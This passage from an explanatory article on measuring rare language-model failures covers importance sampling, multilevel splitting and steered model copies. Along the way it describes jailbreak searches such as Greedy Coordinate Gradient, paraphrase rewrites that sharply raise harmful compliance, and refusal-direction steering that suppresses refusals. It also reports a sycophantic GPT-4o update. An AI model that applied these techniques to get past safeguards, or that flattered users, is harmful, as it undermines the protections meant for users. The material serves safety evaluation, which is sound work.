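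The effect on the overall rate can be large. The ten bad prompts in the example make up 0.001% of use. If someone publishes them and their share rises to 1%, the overall rate goes from about 1 in 100,000 to 9 in 1,000, although the model has not changed. The earlier random test correctly put the rate below 3 in 10,000 for the old pattern of use, but the new rate is thirty times that limit.

Someone who sends only the bad prompts will see a failure rate of 0.9. No mixture of the million prompts can produce a higher rate, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The worst-prompt risk is therefore the highest overall rate that any change in use could cause, as long as people stay within the same set of prompts. A developer worried about attackers has good reason to measure it, even if the worst prompt is very rare today.

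A random sample, by contrast, limits the failure rate only for the distribution it came from. Kaur argues that failures could be confined to a group of prompts that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of later use, so a test with no failures gives no upper limit on the rate in later use. To get one, a tester needs some assumption about how the two distributions are related. For example, if no prompt becomes more than c times as common as it was in the test, the overall rate can grow at most c-fold, and the rule of three becomes 3c/n. When the ten prompts become 1,000 times as common, the test of 10,000 gives a limit of 0.3, which is valid but too high to be much use.

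To measure how far existing tests are from ordinary use, Kaur also compared the prompts in two widely used benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is unsurprising, because the benchmarks were designed to provoke failures. The benchmark prompts may still be close to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

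The same caution applies to Anthropic's automated test of its filters. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreaking prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The 4.4% describes only that collection of attacks. A typical user would presumably see a much lower rate. The person who found the universal jailbreak had a method that worked on every question in the public test.

Jones and colleagues concede that their forecasts assume test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when that is false. They hope past queries will be representative for many kinds of risk, so that developers can draw test prompts from earlier use or a small trial. But they also expect that attackers may adapt to the model and people may put it to new uses. Their disagreement with Wu and Hilton is therefore mostly about which risk to worry about. A failure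 that nobody will trigger by chance can wait if the concern is accidents among ordinary users, but its current rarity is a poor reason to ignore it if the concern is deliberate misuse.

The way people use a model can also change without any attacker. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update had done well on OpenAI's test sets and in a trial with a small number of users, but the company withdrew it within days of release. OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

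What the trial measured was also part of the problem. It sampled real users, so its prompts were realistic, but it measured things like approval ratings and patterns of use, and people liked the flattering model. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests checked for flattery. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because the numbers looked good.

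### Rewording the same request

The million-prompt example leaves open where the bad prompts are. If they were all near one another, a tester could try one prompt from each region and learn roughly how the model responds to the rest. An experiment by Angell and colleagues suggests that this would be unsafe. They asked xAI's Grok-3 to rewrite each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways, using plain paraphrases without jailbreak tricks. Grok-3 refused four requests because they concerned biological hazards, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewrites.

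The researchers then estimated the elicitation probability of each wording for three models, using importance sampling so that 500 responses per wording would be enough. Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. The table gives their estimates for two requests they picked at random.

| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
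| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Spreading xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Spreading xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |
| Belittling someone over their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Belittling someone over their gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Belittling someone over their gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |

The smallest of these numbers are unreliable. An estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² from 500 responses could easily be wrong by a large factor, and the zero means only that the method found no harmful responses. The right-hand column shows the highest of 25 noisy estimates, which tends to be an overestimate.

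Angell and colleagues checked for this by drawing new responses without importance sampling. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewrites. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These responses were not used to choose the rewrites, so noise in the earlier estimates cannot explain the gap.

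Some of the gap may come from changes in meaning. The researchers describe the rewrites as generally equivalent to the originals, but a few of their published examples are milder. One rewrite leaves out the original request's mention of tricking a shop into giving a refund. A model could reasonably be more likely to answer that version, and the judge could still mark the answer as harmful. The experiment used three fairly small open models, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

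Other studies have found similar sensitivity in refusals. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested eight models on harmless prompts. When a model refused a prompt, replacing one ordinary word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by up to 28 percentage points. When a model normally answered a prompt, adding an unrelated word associated with harm raised the refusal rate by up to 49 points. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), a study of GPT-4-series models, warns that a model can look robust on one version of a prompt but refuse inconsistently on slight rephrasings.

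The softmax helps explain how a small change in wording can have such a large effect. Suppose, for simplicity, that whether the model complies depends only on whether its first token begins a refusal or an answer. The odds of an answer are then e raised to the difference between the two tokens' scores (at temperature 1). If a rewording shifts that difference by 7, the odds change by a factor of about 1,100. A moderate change in scores can therefore turn a model that nearly always refuses into one that often complies, and a tester who sees only refusals can't tell how close the model is to that change.

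Because the rewrites are ordinary sentences, they are harder to dismiss as false positives than a meaningless string. People who want the same thing will phrase it differently, so the risk from a request is an average over its wordings, and one bad wording can dominate that average. For example, if people sent Llama-3.1-8B the original request about xenophobia and its 25 rewrites equally often, and only the worst rewrite, with a probability of 0.28, ever led to a failure, the average would be 0.28/26, or about 1 in 93. That is more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording. A tester who sent only the original, 10,000 times, would almost certainly see no failure and would put its elicitation probability below 3 in 10,000. That limit would be correct for the original wording but about 36 times lower than the average over all 26 wordings.

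## How can a search over prompts yield a probability?

A search picks dangerous prompts far more often than users send them, so its prompts cause failures at a much higher rate than users' prompts do. To correct for this, a tester can give each prompt drawn a weight, which is the probability that users send it divided by the probability that the search picks it. If each failure counts by its weight instead of as 1, the average over all the prompts drawn is an estimate of the failure rate for users' prompts.

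### Reweighting the failures

Write D(x) for the probability that a user sends prompt x, and q(x) for the probability that the tester's procedure draws it. The distribution q is called the proposal distribution. The overall rate is a sum over all prompts:

r = Σ D(x) × p(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

r = Σ q(x) × [D(x) / q(x)] × p(x)

The right-hand side is an average over prompts drawn from q. The tester can therefore draw n prompts from q, take one response to each, and calculate

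estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × h(yᵢ), where w(x) = D(x) / q(x)

If the procedure draws a prompt 500 times as often as users send it, each failure on that prompt counts as 1/500. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, as long as q can draw any prompt that users might send and that might cause a failure. If that condition holds, the choice of q affects only how widely the estimates scatter.

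In the earlier example of a million equally likely prompts, suppose a search has listed the 1,000 risky ones without identifying which ten are the worst. For each draw, the tester tosses a coin and takes a prompt from the whole million on heads or from the list on tails.

| Prompts | Elicitation probability | Weight of a failure | Expected failures in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999,000 | 1 in 10 million | 2 | 0.0005 |
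| 990 | 1 in 1,000 | about 0.002 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | about 0.002 | 45 |

The tester sees about 50 failures, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 10⁻⁵, which is the true rate. With 50 failures of equal weight, the relative error is about 1/√50, or 14%. With plain sampling, the tester would need about five million draws to see as many failures.

The 14% excludes runs in which one of the 999,000 safe prompts fails, which happens about once in 2,000 runs. That failure has a weight of 2, a thousand times that of the others, and raises the estimate to about 20 times the true rate. Including such runs raises the standard error to about 46% of the rate. But a tester would notice such a run, because one failure would make up nearly all of the estimate.

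### When the search misses the worst prompts

Suppose the search finds the 990 moderately risky prompts but misses the ten worst. The tester tosses the coin as before, using the shorter list. The ten missed prompts can now turn up only among the roughly 5,000 draws from the whole million, and there is less than a 5% chance that those draws include a failure on any of the ten.

In more than 95% of runs, then, the tester sees only the failures on the 990 listed prompts, about five, and the estimate is near 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true value. In most of the other runs, one of the ten prompts fails once. That failure counts as 2 and makes the estimate about 20 times too high. These errors cancel on average, so the method is unbiased, but almost no single run gives an estimate close to the true value.

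The tester also couldn't tell from a typical run that the estimate is too low. From five failures of equal weight, the tester would calculate a 95% interval of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, but the true rate is more than four times the upper end. More draws help only slowly. The tester would need about 670,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing one of the ten fail, twice as many as with plain sampling, because half of the draws are taken from the list.

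Even that would not help if the tester had drawn only from the list, because the procedure would have no chance of drawing the ten prompts. The estimate would settle at 10⁻⁶ however long the test ran.

The draws from the whole million support a limit on what the search missed. They are an ordinary random sample, so if no unlisted prompt fails in 5,000 draws, the rule of three puts the contribution of unlisted prompts to the failure rate below 6 in 10,000. But that limit is 60 times the true overall rate, and it is the same whether the search found the ten prompts or missed them. To report 10⁻⁵ instead, the tester needs another reason to think the search was thorough.

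### Learning where an agent fails

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to trained agents at DeepMind. One agent drove a simulated car, and another kept a simulated humanoid robot on its feet. Each test began from a random starting condition (the equivalent of a prompt), such as the shape of the track or the robot's pose. The humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 tests, too rarely for the researchers to learn a pattern from its falls. They therefore trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, using records from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often.

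To draw from q, they generated random starting conditions and kept each one with a probability that rose with its predicted risk. They showed that the best q(x) is proportional to D(x) × √p(x). A prompt that causes failure 90% of the time is 900 times as risky as one that does so once in 1,000, but if D(x) is the same for both, the tester should draw it only 30 times as often. If the tester drew the safer prompt any less, its occasional failures would get such large weights that the estimate would become erratic.

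The researchers measured how many tests each method needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. For the driving agent, importance sampling needed 750 tests and plain sampling needed 11,000. For the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 and plain sampling needed 510,000. The savings were much greater when the goal was only to find one failure, at 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid in the median case. A search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes much to the rate.

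Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the chance of failure under some conditions, a limited sample will often give too low an estimate. They suggest also running plain sampling and using its result whenever it finds several failures. The tester then never does more than about twice the work of plain sampling, but this is weak protection against a missed cluster. In the million-prompt example, 10,000 plain draws would find no failures 90% of the time, and the tester would then use the estimate that is ten times too low.

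### Turning a jailbreak search into a sampler

Wu and Hilton wanted to test estimators for language models against known answers, so they chose a task artificial enough to measure by brute force. Their prompts were strings of about 20 to 35 tokens, most of them drawn independently from a fixed list. They used eight such prompt distributions, including ones made up of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, English words and Spanish words. The strings are mostly nonsense, but each one's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the weights are easy to calculate. The target behaviour was outputting one given token.

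The researchers used three small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models), with one, two and four layers. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² random prompts, about 4.3 billion, and recorded how often the model ranked each token highest. They then picked tokens, 256 in most cases, with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimator a budget of about 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls. With that budget, plain sampling would produce even a token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ only 0.66 times on average, and would not produce most of the others at all.

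Two of the estimators search for prompts and reweight what they find. Independent token gradient importance sampling, or ITGIS, adjusts the probability of each token at each position:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(s/T)

Here s measures how much that token, in that position, tends to raise the model's score for the target token, and the setting T controls how strongly the sampler favours tokens with a high s. With T at 1, if one token's s is 2 higher than another's, the sampler multiplies the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's by about seven.

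ITGIS gets s from gradients. In each of 256 rounds, it draws 256 prompts, averages their gradients and updates the token probabilities for the next draw. Each round also produces a reweighted estimate, and the final estimate is the average of these. Because ITGIS scores each position separately, it can't represent interactions between positions. For example, it couldn't capture a case where the target token appears only when the last two tokens of the prompt are identical.

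Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling, or MHIS, scores the prompt as a whole. Its proposal distribution is

q(x) ∝ D(x) × e^(M(x)/T)

where M(x) is the model's score for the target token after prompt x. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, because that would require scoring every possible prompt. MHIS instead takes a random walk from prompt to prompt. At each step it picks a position at random, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance probability depends on how q rates the new prompt against the old one, with a correction for how readily the walk would propose the reverse change. Over a long enough walk, this rule makes the sampler visit prompts in proportion to q.

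MHIS takes its method of proposing replacements from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a jailbreak search that swaps tokens to make a model comply. The original search keeps the most effective swaps and ends with a prompt, but it doesn't show how likely the search was to reach that prompt. MHIS favours tokens that are both effective and common under D, and sometimes accepts a swap that lowers the target's score. This makes the search somewhat slower, but it gives the tester the relative probability of every prompt it visits, which is needed to calculate the weights.

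Wu and Hilton argue that any red-teaming method can become an estimator in this way, as long as the tester can calculate the weights. This condition excludes much existing red-teaming. A human tester who writes a successful prompt doesn't know how likely they were to write exactly that prompt.

### Estimating without an example

Both estimators return zero if they never find a prompt that produces the target. That would happen with SHA-256, the hash function in Wu and Hilton's earlier example, although the probability there is easy to calculate. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, so each has a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷.

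Mistaking a probability of 10⁻⁷⁷ for zero would harm nobody. The same mistake could matter for a failure with a probability of 10⁻¹², which would occur about once every three years in a service that handles a billion prompts a day.

Their third estimator, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), is designed to exploit this by working with the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Just before the model chooses a token, a fixed formula turns a long list of these activations into a score for every token. The formula determines which lists would give the target token the highest score, even if no prompt in the sample produced such a list.

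QLD runs 65,536 random prompts and records a list of numbers that the model computes for each. It splits every list into the part that lies along a direction favouring the target and the remainder. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, which makes about 4.3 billion artificial lists. The estimated probability is the share of these lists in which the target scores highest.

Suppose 100 students sit two exams and none gets a combined mark of at least 190 out of 200. The results alone suggest that the probability of reaching 190 is zero. Pairing every mark on the first exam with every mark on the second gives 10,000 combinations, and a few may reach 190. The fraction that do is a good estimate of the probability if the two marks are unrelated, but it is too low if students who do well on one exam tend to do well on the other.

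QLD also assumes that the two parts are independent. It chooses them to be uncorrelated, but they can still be related in ways that matter for extreme values. More data can't remove an error that comes from this assumption. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD far more than 65,536 prompts, it improved and then levelled off, still less accurate than the search-based estimators.

The table shows the typical factor by which each method's estimates were off, averaged over the eight distributions. These factors are converted from the paper's squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The fourth method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The last row shows the error from using the same best guess for every token, which is about as well as plain sampling could do on this budget.

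| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Bell curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| One guess for all tokens | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |

The search-based estimators did best on every model. ITGIS was the best of them on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens. If that trend continues, ITGIS would be a poor choice for the models people use.

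An error factor of five is useful when the probabilities span four orders of magnitude, but these figures overstate the methods' accuracy. Many of the estimates were zero, which the scoring rules can't handle. Before scoring, the researchers therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester with a real model wouldn't have.

The task is also much easier than estimating harmful behaviour. As ARC points out, developers could block a single dangerous token. The failures they worry about involve long responses or a series of actions, and occur on prompts whose tokens depend on one another.

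### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Importance sampling has to reach the rare event in one jump, from a proposal distribution that someone has to design. Multilevel splitting gets there in stages. It needs a score s(x) that rises as an input gets closer to failure and reaches zero when the input fails. The tester sets a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0 and writes the failure probability as a product:

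P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_K₋₁)

If each factor is about one in ten, nine levels are enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹, and a tester can measure each factor with a modest sample.

The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw a set of inputs from D and score them.
2. Set the next level so that the top tenth of the inputs reach it, and discard the rest.
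3. Copy the survivors until the set is back to full size.
4. Move each copy by a random walk that follows D but rejects any step below the current level, so that the copies become different from one another.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

The estimate is 0.1 for each completed level, multiplied together, times the share of the last set that fails.

Physicists devised splitting in the 1950s to study how particles pass through a barrier. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied it to neural networks, mostly image classifiers, in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They estimated how often a small random change to an image would change its label, scoring each altered image by the margin by which a wrong label beat the right one.

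One test used a network small enough for exact mathematical checking. The network predicted whether two cars would collide, and 172 of its 500 properties were known to have violations. Splitting found a violation of all 172, taking about three seconds per property. Plain sampling, with ten billion samples per property, took about three minutes each and missed the eight rarest. Where violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure, the two methods agreed.

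Splitting works only if following the score leads towards failures. It wouldn't work with the hash function, because a prompt whose code nearly matches the chosen one is no closer than any other prompt to one whose code matches exactly. Splitting will also miss failures, just as a search would, if all the survivors at an early level come from one kind of input and the walk can't reach the other kinds where those failures lie. Webb and colleagues add that when an effective adversary chooses the inputs, the distance to the nearest violation may matter more than how common violations are.

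Text is harder to handle than images because a walk can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids the problem by splitting on activations, the model's internal lists of numbers. The method collects activations for random prompts, fits a probability distribution to them, and lets the walk move through possible activations. The score is the target token's margin over its closest rival. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) similarly shifts effort among partly written responses.

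Parulekar and Liu tested their method on Wu and Hilton's models, distributions and measured probabilities, and found that the best estimator depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalises underestimates. When it penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD beat splitting, because QLD tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's main scoring rule also penalised underestimates much more heavily, with a penalty of about 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and about 1.4 for one ten times too high.

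The search-based estimators ranked first in the original study, although they often returned zero for the rarest tokens. That study adjusted the outputs using the true probabilities, which replaced the zeros with small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu used a scoring rule that can handle zeros, so they did not need the adjustment. This difference probably explains much of the change in ranking.

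QLD's overestimates grow as the token gets rarer, and nobody can tell how large they are without knowing the true probability. A safety team might reasonably prefer an estimator that errs on the high side, but it couldn't treat these overestimates as a fixed safety margin. Splitting's estimates centre more closely on the truth but scatter more from token to token, so a tester assessing only one behaviour gets a single estimate that could fall anywhere in that scatter.

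The "true" values in the comparison are also imprecise at low probabilities. At 10⁻⁹, they have a relative error of about 48%, because the 4.3 billion prompts behind them contain only about four occurrences. Some of the activations that the walk reaches may not correspond to any prompt. The estimate is a probability under the fitted distribution, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of the worst underestimates to a poor fit in its tails.

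### A probability over constructed prompts

All the methods for language models described so far need the model's scores, gradients or activations, which outsiders can't get for most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) introduced RARETRAP, which needs only prompts and responses. RARETRAP uses an engineering method called subset simulation, which *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats as another name for adaptive splitting.

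RARETRAP builds each prompt from 200 random numbers so that a random walk can move smoothly through text. A fixed formula turns the numbers into 40 points in the space where a small language model, called the surrogate, represents its tokens. The token nearest to each point fills one slot of the prompt, and the resulting text goes to the model under test. A small change to the 200 numbers changes some of the tokens. The procedure does not ensure that the 40 tokens form a sentence.

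The researchers studied responses that run to 20,000 tokens or more, which cost the provider money, and responses that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Both behaviours have a natural score. For example, a response of 8,000 tokens is closer to the length threshold than one of 800. Refusals to give weapon instructions have no obvious score of this kind, so a tester would need a judge that could grade how close a response came to giving them.

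The test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort illustrates the arithmetic. Of the first 1,000 responses, the longest tenth had at least 878 tokens. RARETRAP altered the prompts behind them to get a new set of 1,000, all with responses at least that long, and the longest tenth of those reached 1,719 tokens. The next level was 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

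0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴

This took 3,700 responses. Plain sampling would have found one or two failures on average in that many. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

In four cases common enough to check by plain sampling, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell inside the plain-sampling interval. Eshra and colleagues don't claim accuracy for much rarer events. In one of their sensitivity tests, which used 100 random numbers per prompt instead of 200, the method produced no estimate after 5,500 responses from Qwen3-14B because the length threshold failed to rise at one level.

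Even a perfectly accurate result would be the probability that a prompt made by this formula leads to a very long response, which can be far from the rate in real use. When the researchers replaced one surrogate with another, which changes the prompts, some estimates moved by a factor of more than 50. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, for example, produced 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts with its own tokens as the surrogate, but on 0.93% with those of Qwen3-0.6B. A safety filter used by Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which suggests that they bear little resemblance to ordinary requests. The researchers describe the numbers as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

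Reweighting can't convert them into a real-world rate either. Importance sampling requires the constructed distribution to include every prompt that users might send and that might make the model fail. This formula has practically no chance of producing most real questions, so their failures would be missing, like those of the ten prompts that the search overlooked.

The estimates are more useful for comparing models on the same constructed prompts. Among the ten open-weight models, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated probability of a very long response ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, a difference too large for sampling error to explain. Estimates of smaller differences still depend on the formula. Qwen3.8-27B gave very long responses 55 times as often as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning with one surrogate and 13 times as often with another. A developer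 could run the same test before and after trying to fix the behaviour, but an improvement on these prompts might not carry over to users' prompts.

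## How can rare responses to a single prompt be counted?

Importance sampling also works when the prompt stays fixed and only the response varies. The tester can sample responses from a copy of the model that has been altered to misbehave more often. As before, the tester weights each failure, here by the probability that the original model would write that response divided by the probability that the altered copy would. Anyone who has the model's parameters (the learned numbers inside it) can calculate both probabilities exactly, whereas the probability that a user would send a given prompt can seldom be calculated exactly.

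### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell and colleagues built their estimator this way. For example, if the copy writes a certain harmful response once in 50 draws and the original would write it once in 100,000, the response has a weight of 0.0005.

The researchers made the copy less safe with activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it generates text and needs no retraining. The average activations on harmful and harmless requests differ along a direction linked to refusing. Weakening the activations along that direction makes the model refuse less often, and the tester can choose how much to weaken them.

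Two further adjustments keep the steered copy close to the original model. The first is mixing, in which the software takes a weighted average of the two models' probabilities at each token, with weights that the tester sets, and draws the token from the result. If the original has a weight of 10%, every token is at least a tenth as likely as it was in the original, so every response that the original could write remains possible.

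The other adjustment is switching, in which the steered model writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. For every later token, the two probabilities in the weight are equal and cancel. Switching suits failures that depend on the opening words, for example on whether the response begins with a refusal.

The tester then has to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. An ideal proposal would draw only failures, in the same relative proportions as the original model produces them. Every response would then have a weight of exactly p(x), so a single draw would be enough to find p(x). Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the failures, so Angell and colleagues looked for the closest one available.

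The researchers used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests. They drew responses under randomly chosen settings, picked out the harmful ones and weighted them so that the collection resembled the original model's failures. They then calculated how probable each combination of settings would make those responses, and chose the combination that scored highest. Scoring a combination requires no new responses. For each model, they used one combination for all the requests.

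### Why a stronger push can give a worse estimate

The best copy may not be the one that misbehaves most often. Suppose the original model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 responses. It complies bluntly in a fifth of those cases and adds a warning in the rest. The table compares two altered copies of this model.

| | Original | Gentle push | Strong push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of blunt compliance | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
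| Probability of compliance with a warning | 0.00008 | 0.15 | 0.0005 |
| Probability of refusal | 0.9999 | 0.80 | 0.0495 |
| Weight of a blunt failure | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00002 |
| Weight of a failure with a warning | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.16 |

In 500 responses from the gently pushed copy, the tester sees about 100 failures of similar weight, and the estimate has a relative error of 9%. Plain sampling of 500 responses would find no failures 95% of the time.

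The strongly pushed copy fails in 95% of its responses, but almost always bluntly. In 78% of runs of 500 responses, it never complies while adding a warning, and the estimate is about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. Most of the other runs contain one such response, which adds 0.16/500, or 32 in 100,000, to the estimate and makes it more than three times the true rate.

The general rule appears in Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Let n be the number of responses drawn from the copy, let g be the share of the copy's responses that are failures, and let v measure how unevenly the push has raised the probabilities of different failures. If every failure has become more likely by the same factor, v is zero. Then

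relative error = √((1 − g + v) / (n × g))

With plain sampling, g equals p(x) and v is zero. In the example, the gentle push raises g to 0.2 and leaves v at about 0.01. The strong push raises g to 0.95, but it also raises v to about 1,200.

Long responses make the weights more erratic, because each weight is a product with one factor per token. Suppose a natural-sounding failure has 100 tokens and the push makes each of them 10% less likely. The weight grows by a factor of (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000. If the original model generates every token after the tenth, the weight grows by a factor of only 2.9.

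The tester may not notice this problem, just as they may not notice the prompts that a search missed. In the 78% of runs with only blunt failures, the tester would calculate a relative error of about 1%. Yang and colleagues warn that evenly spread weights in a sample can't prove that the proposal covers failures missing from the sample.

Angell and colleagues checked their choice of settings by comparing estimates from 500 responses with counts from 10,000, using several steering strengths. The settings from the cross-entropy method gave the smallest error on every model.

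### How well the estimates match long counts

The main test used the 313 harmful requests and five models from the 10,000-sample experiment. For each request, the researchers drew 1,000 responses from the altered copy and compared the reweighted estimate with the count from 10,000 ordinary responses. Most estimates were close to the counts, with a tenth as many responses. The researchers estimate that the method reduces the sampling needed by a factor of 10 to 20 overall, and report that 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴.

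They also measured two failures that harmless questions can provoke. One was sycophancy, such as agreeing with whatever opinion the user has stated, and the other was hallucination, such as inventing facts about the mating habits of the nonexistent "Pacific Tree Octopus". They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 20 leading questions for each failure. A response counted only if the judge also found it coherent, which excluded garbled text from heavily steered models.

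Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions. The error formula predicts this, because plain sampling gets less accurate as p(x) falls, while the error of importance sampling depends on how often the altered copy fails and how even the weights are. If the original model already hallucinates in a large share of its responses, steering it can't make the estimate much more accurate.

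The evidence is much weaker for the rarest failures. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the long count contains about one failure per request, so its estimate can easily be off severalfold. Angell and colleagues left out every request with no harmful response in 10,000. This excluded almost no requests for Llama-3.2-1B but 82% of them for Olmo-3-7B, leaving only 56.

Excluding requests with no failures distorts the comparison at low rates. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 stays in the comparison only if it fails at least once in 10,000 responses, so its measured rate is at least ten times too high, and a correct estimate from importance sampling would look far too low. The excluded requests could also have revealed overestimates. An estimate of 1 in 100, for example, would clearly be wrong for a request with no failures in 10,000 responses.

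Another of their results partly makes up for this. With 500 responses per request, importance sampling gave non-zero estimates for many more requests than plain sampling did with 1,000, although this doesn't show that the estimates were accurate.

Reweighting doesn't correct the judge's mistakes either. In the example with the gentle push, a refusal has a weight of 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among the 500 responses, the estimate rises by 1.25/500, which is 25 times the true rate. The smaller sample does make checking easier, because a person can read the roughly 100 flagged responses in an afternoon.

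The method also requires the model's parameters, to steer the copy and calculate the weights. Angell and colleagues tested only single prompts and models that answer without reasoning at length first, but they give formulas for extending the method. With a reasoning model, the weight must cover the reasoning as well as the answer, which can add thousands of factors. In a conversation, the tester also needs a simulated user to reply to each response.

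### Failures too rare to supply examples

Yang and colleagues object that Angell's approach needs examples of the failure to find a steering direction and choose the settings, and that these are hard to get when the failure is very rare. The objection matters less for harmful requests, because Angell and colleagues found the refusal direction by comparing prompts, and the steered copies of the model produced plenty of harmful responses for choosing the settings. It matters more for a failure that no known way of steering makes common.

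Their alternative, Iterative Unalignment, trains the altered copy instead of steering it. The tester supplies a training signal that rises as failure becomes more likely, even if no failure has occurred. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete important data, the signal could be the probability of issuing a delete command. A penalty keeps the copy from moving too far from the original, and it increases when the weights become uneven.

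The researchers tested this mostly on an artificial failure, in which a chosen word appears somewhere in the next 10 to 50 tokens. They could calculate the true probability of this failure accurately, because a model computes the chance of the word at every step even when it picks another. This let them check estimates of probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Measuring a probability that low to within 10% would take about 10¹¹ plain samples.

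Researchers estimated the probabilities of 60 events on the 2019 model GPT-2 Small, using 128 responses per estimate after training. The true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, and typically 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 15 of the true value. That margin is wide, but a developer could still tell whether to expect one failure a day or a thousand. Efficiency gains were smaller on Gemma-2, a model about 20 times larger, and for events that required three words in any order.

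Training the copy for one of these single-word events took 38,400 responses. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, the method still needed less than 1/800 of the computing time of plain sampling. No comparable evidence exists for harmful behaviour, where the tester would have to invent a training signal. If the signal doesn't cover one type of failure, the copy may never learn to fail that way, which would make the estimate too low.

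### Leaving the model unaltered

A tester can also keep the original model and decide which partly written responses to continue. Liu and colleagues do this with Weighted Ensemble, a method that physicists introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins come together. It works as follows:

1. Start n responses, each with a weight of 1/n.
2. Let the model extend all of them by a set number of tokens.
3. Sort the partial responses into groups according to how likely they seem to end in failure.
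4. Redraw each group so that all groups have about the same number of members, and divide the group's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

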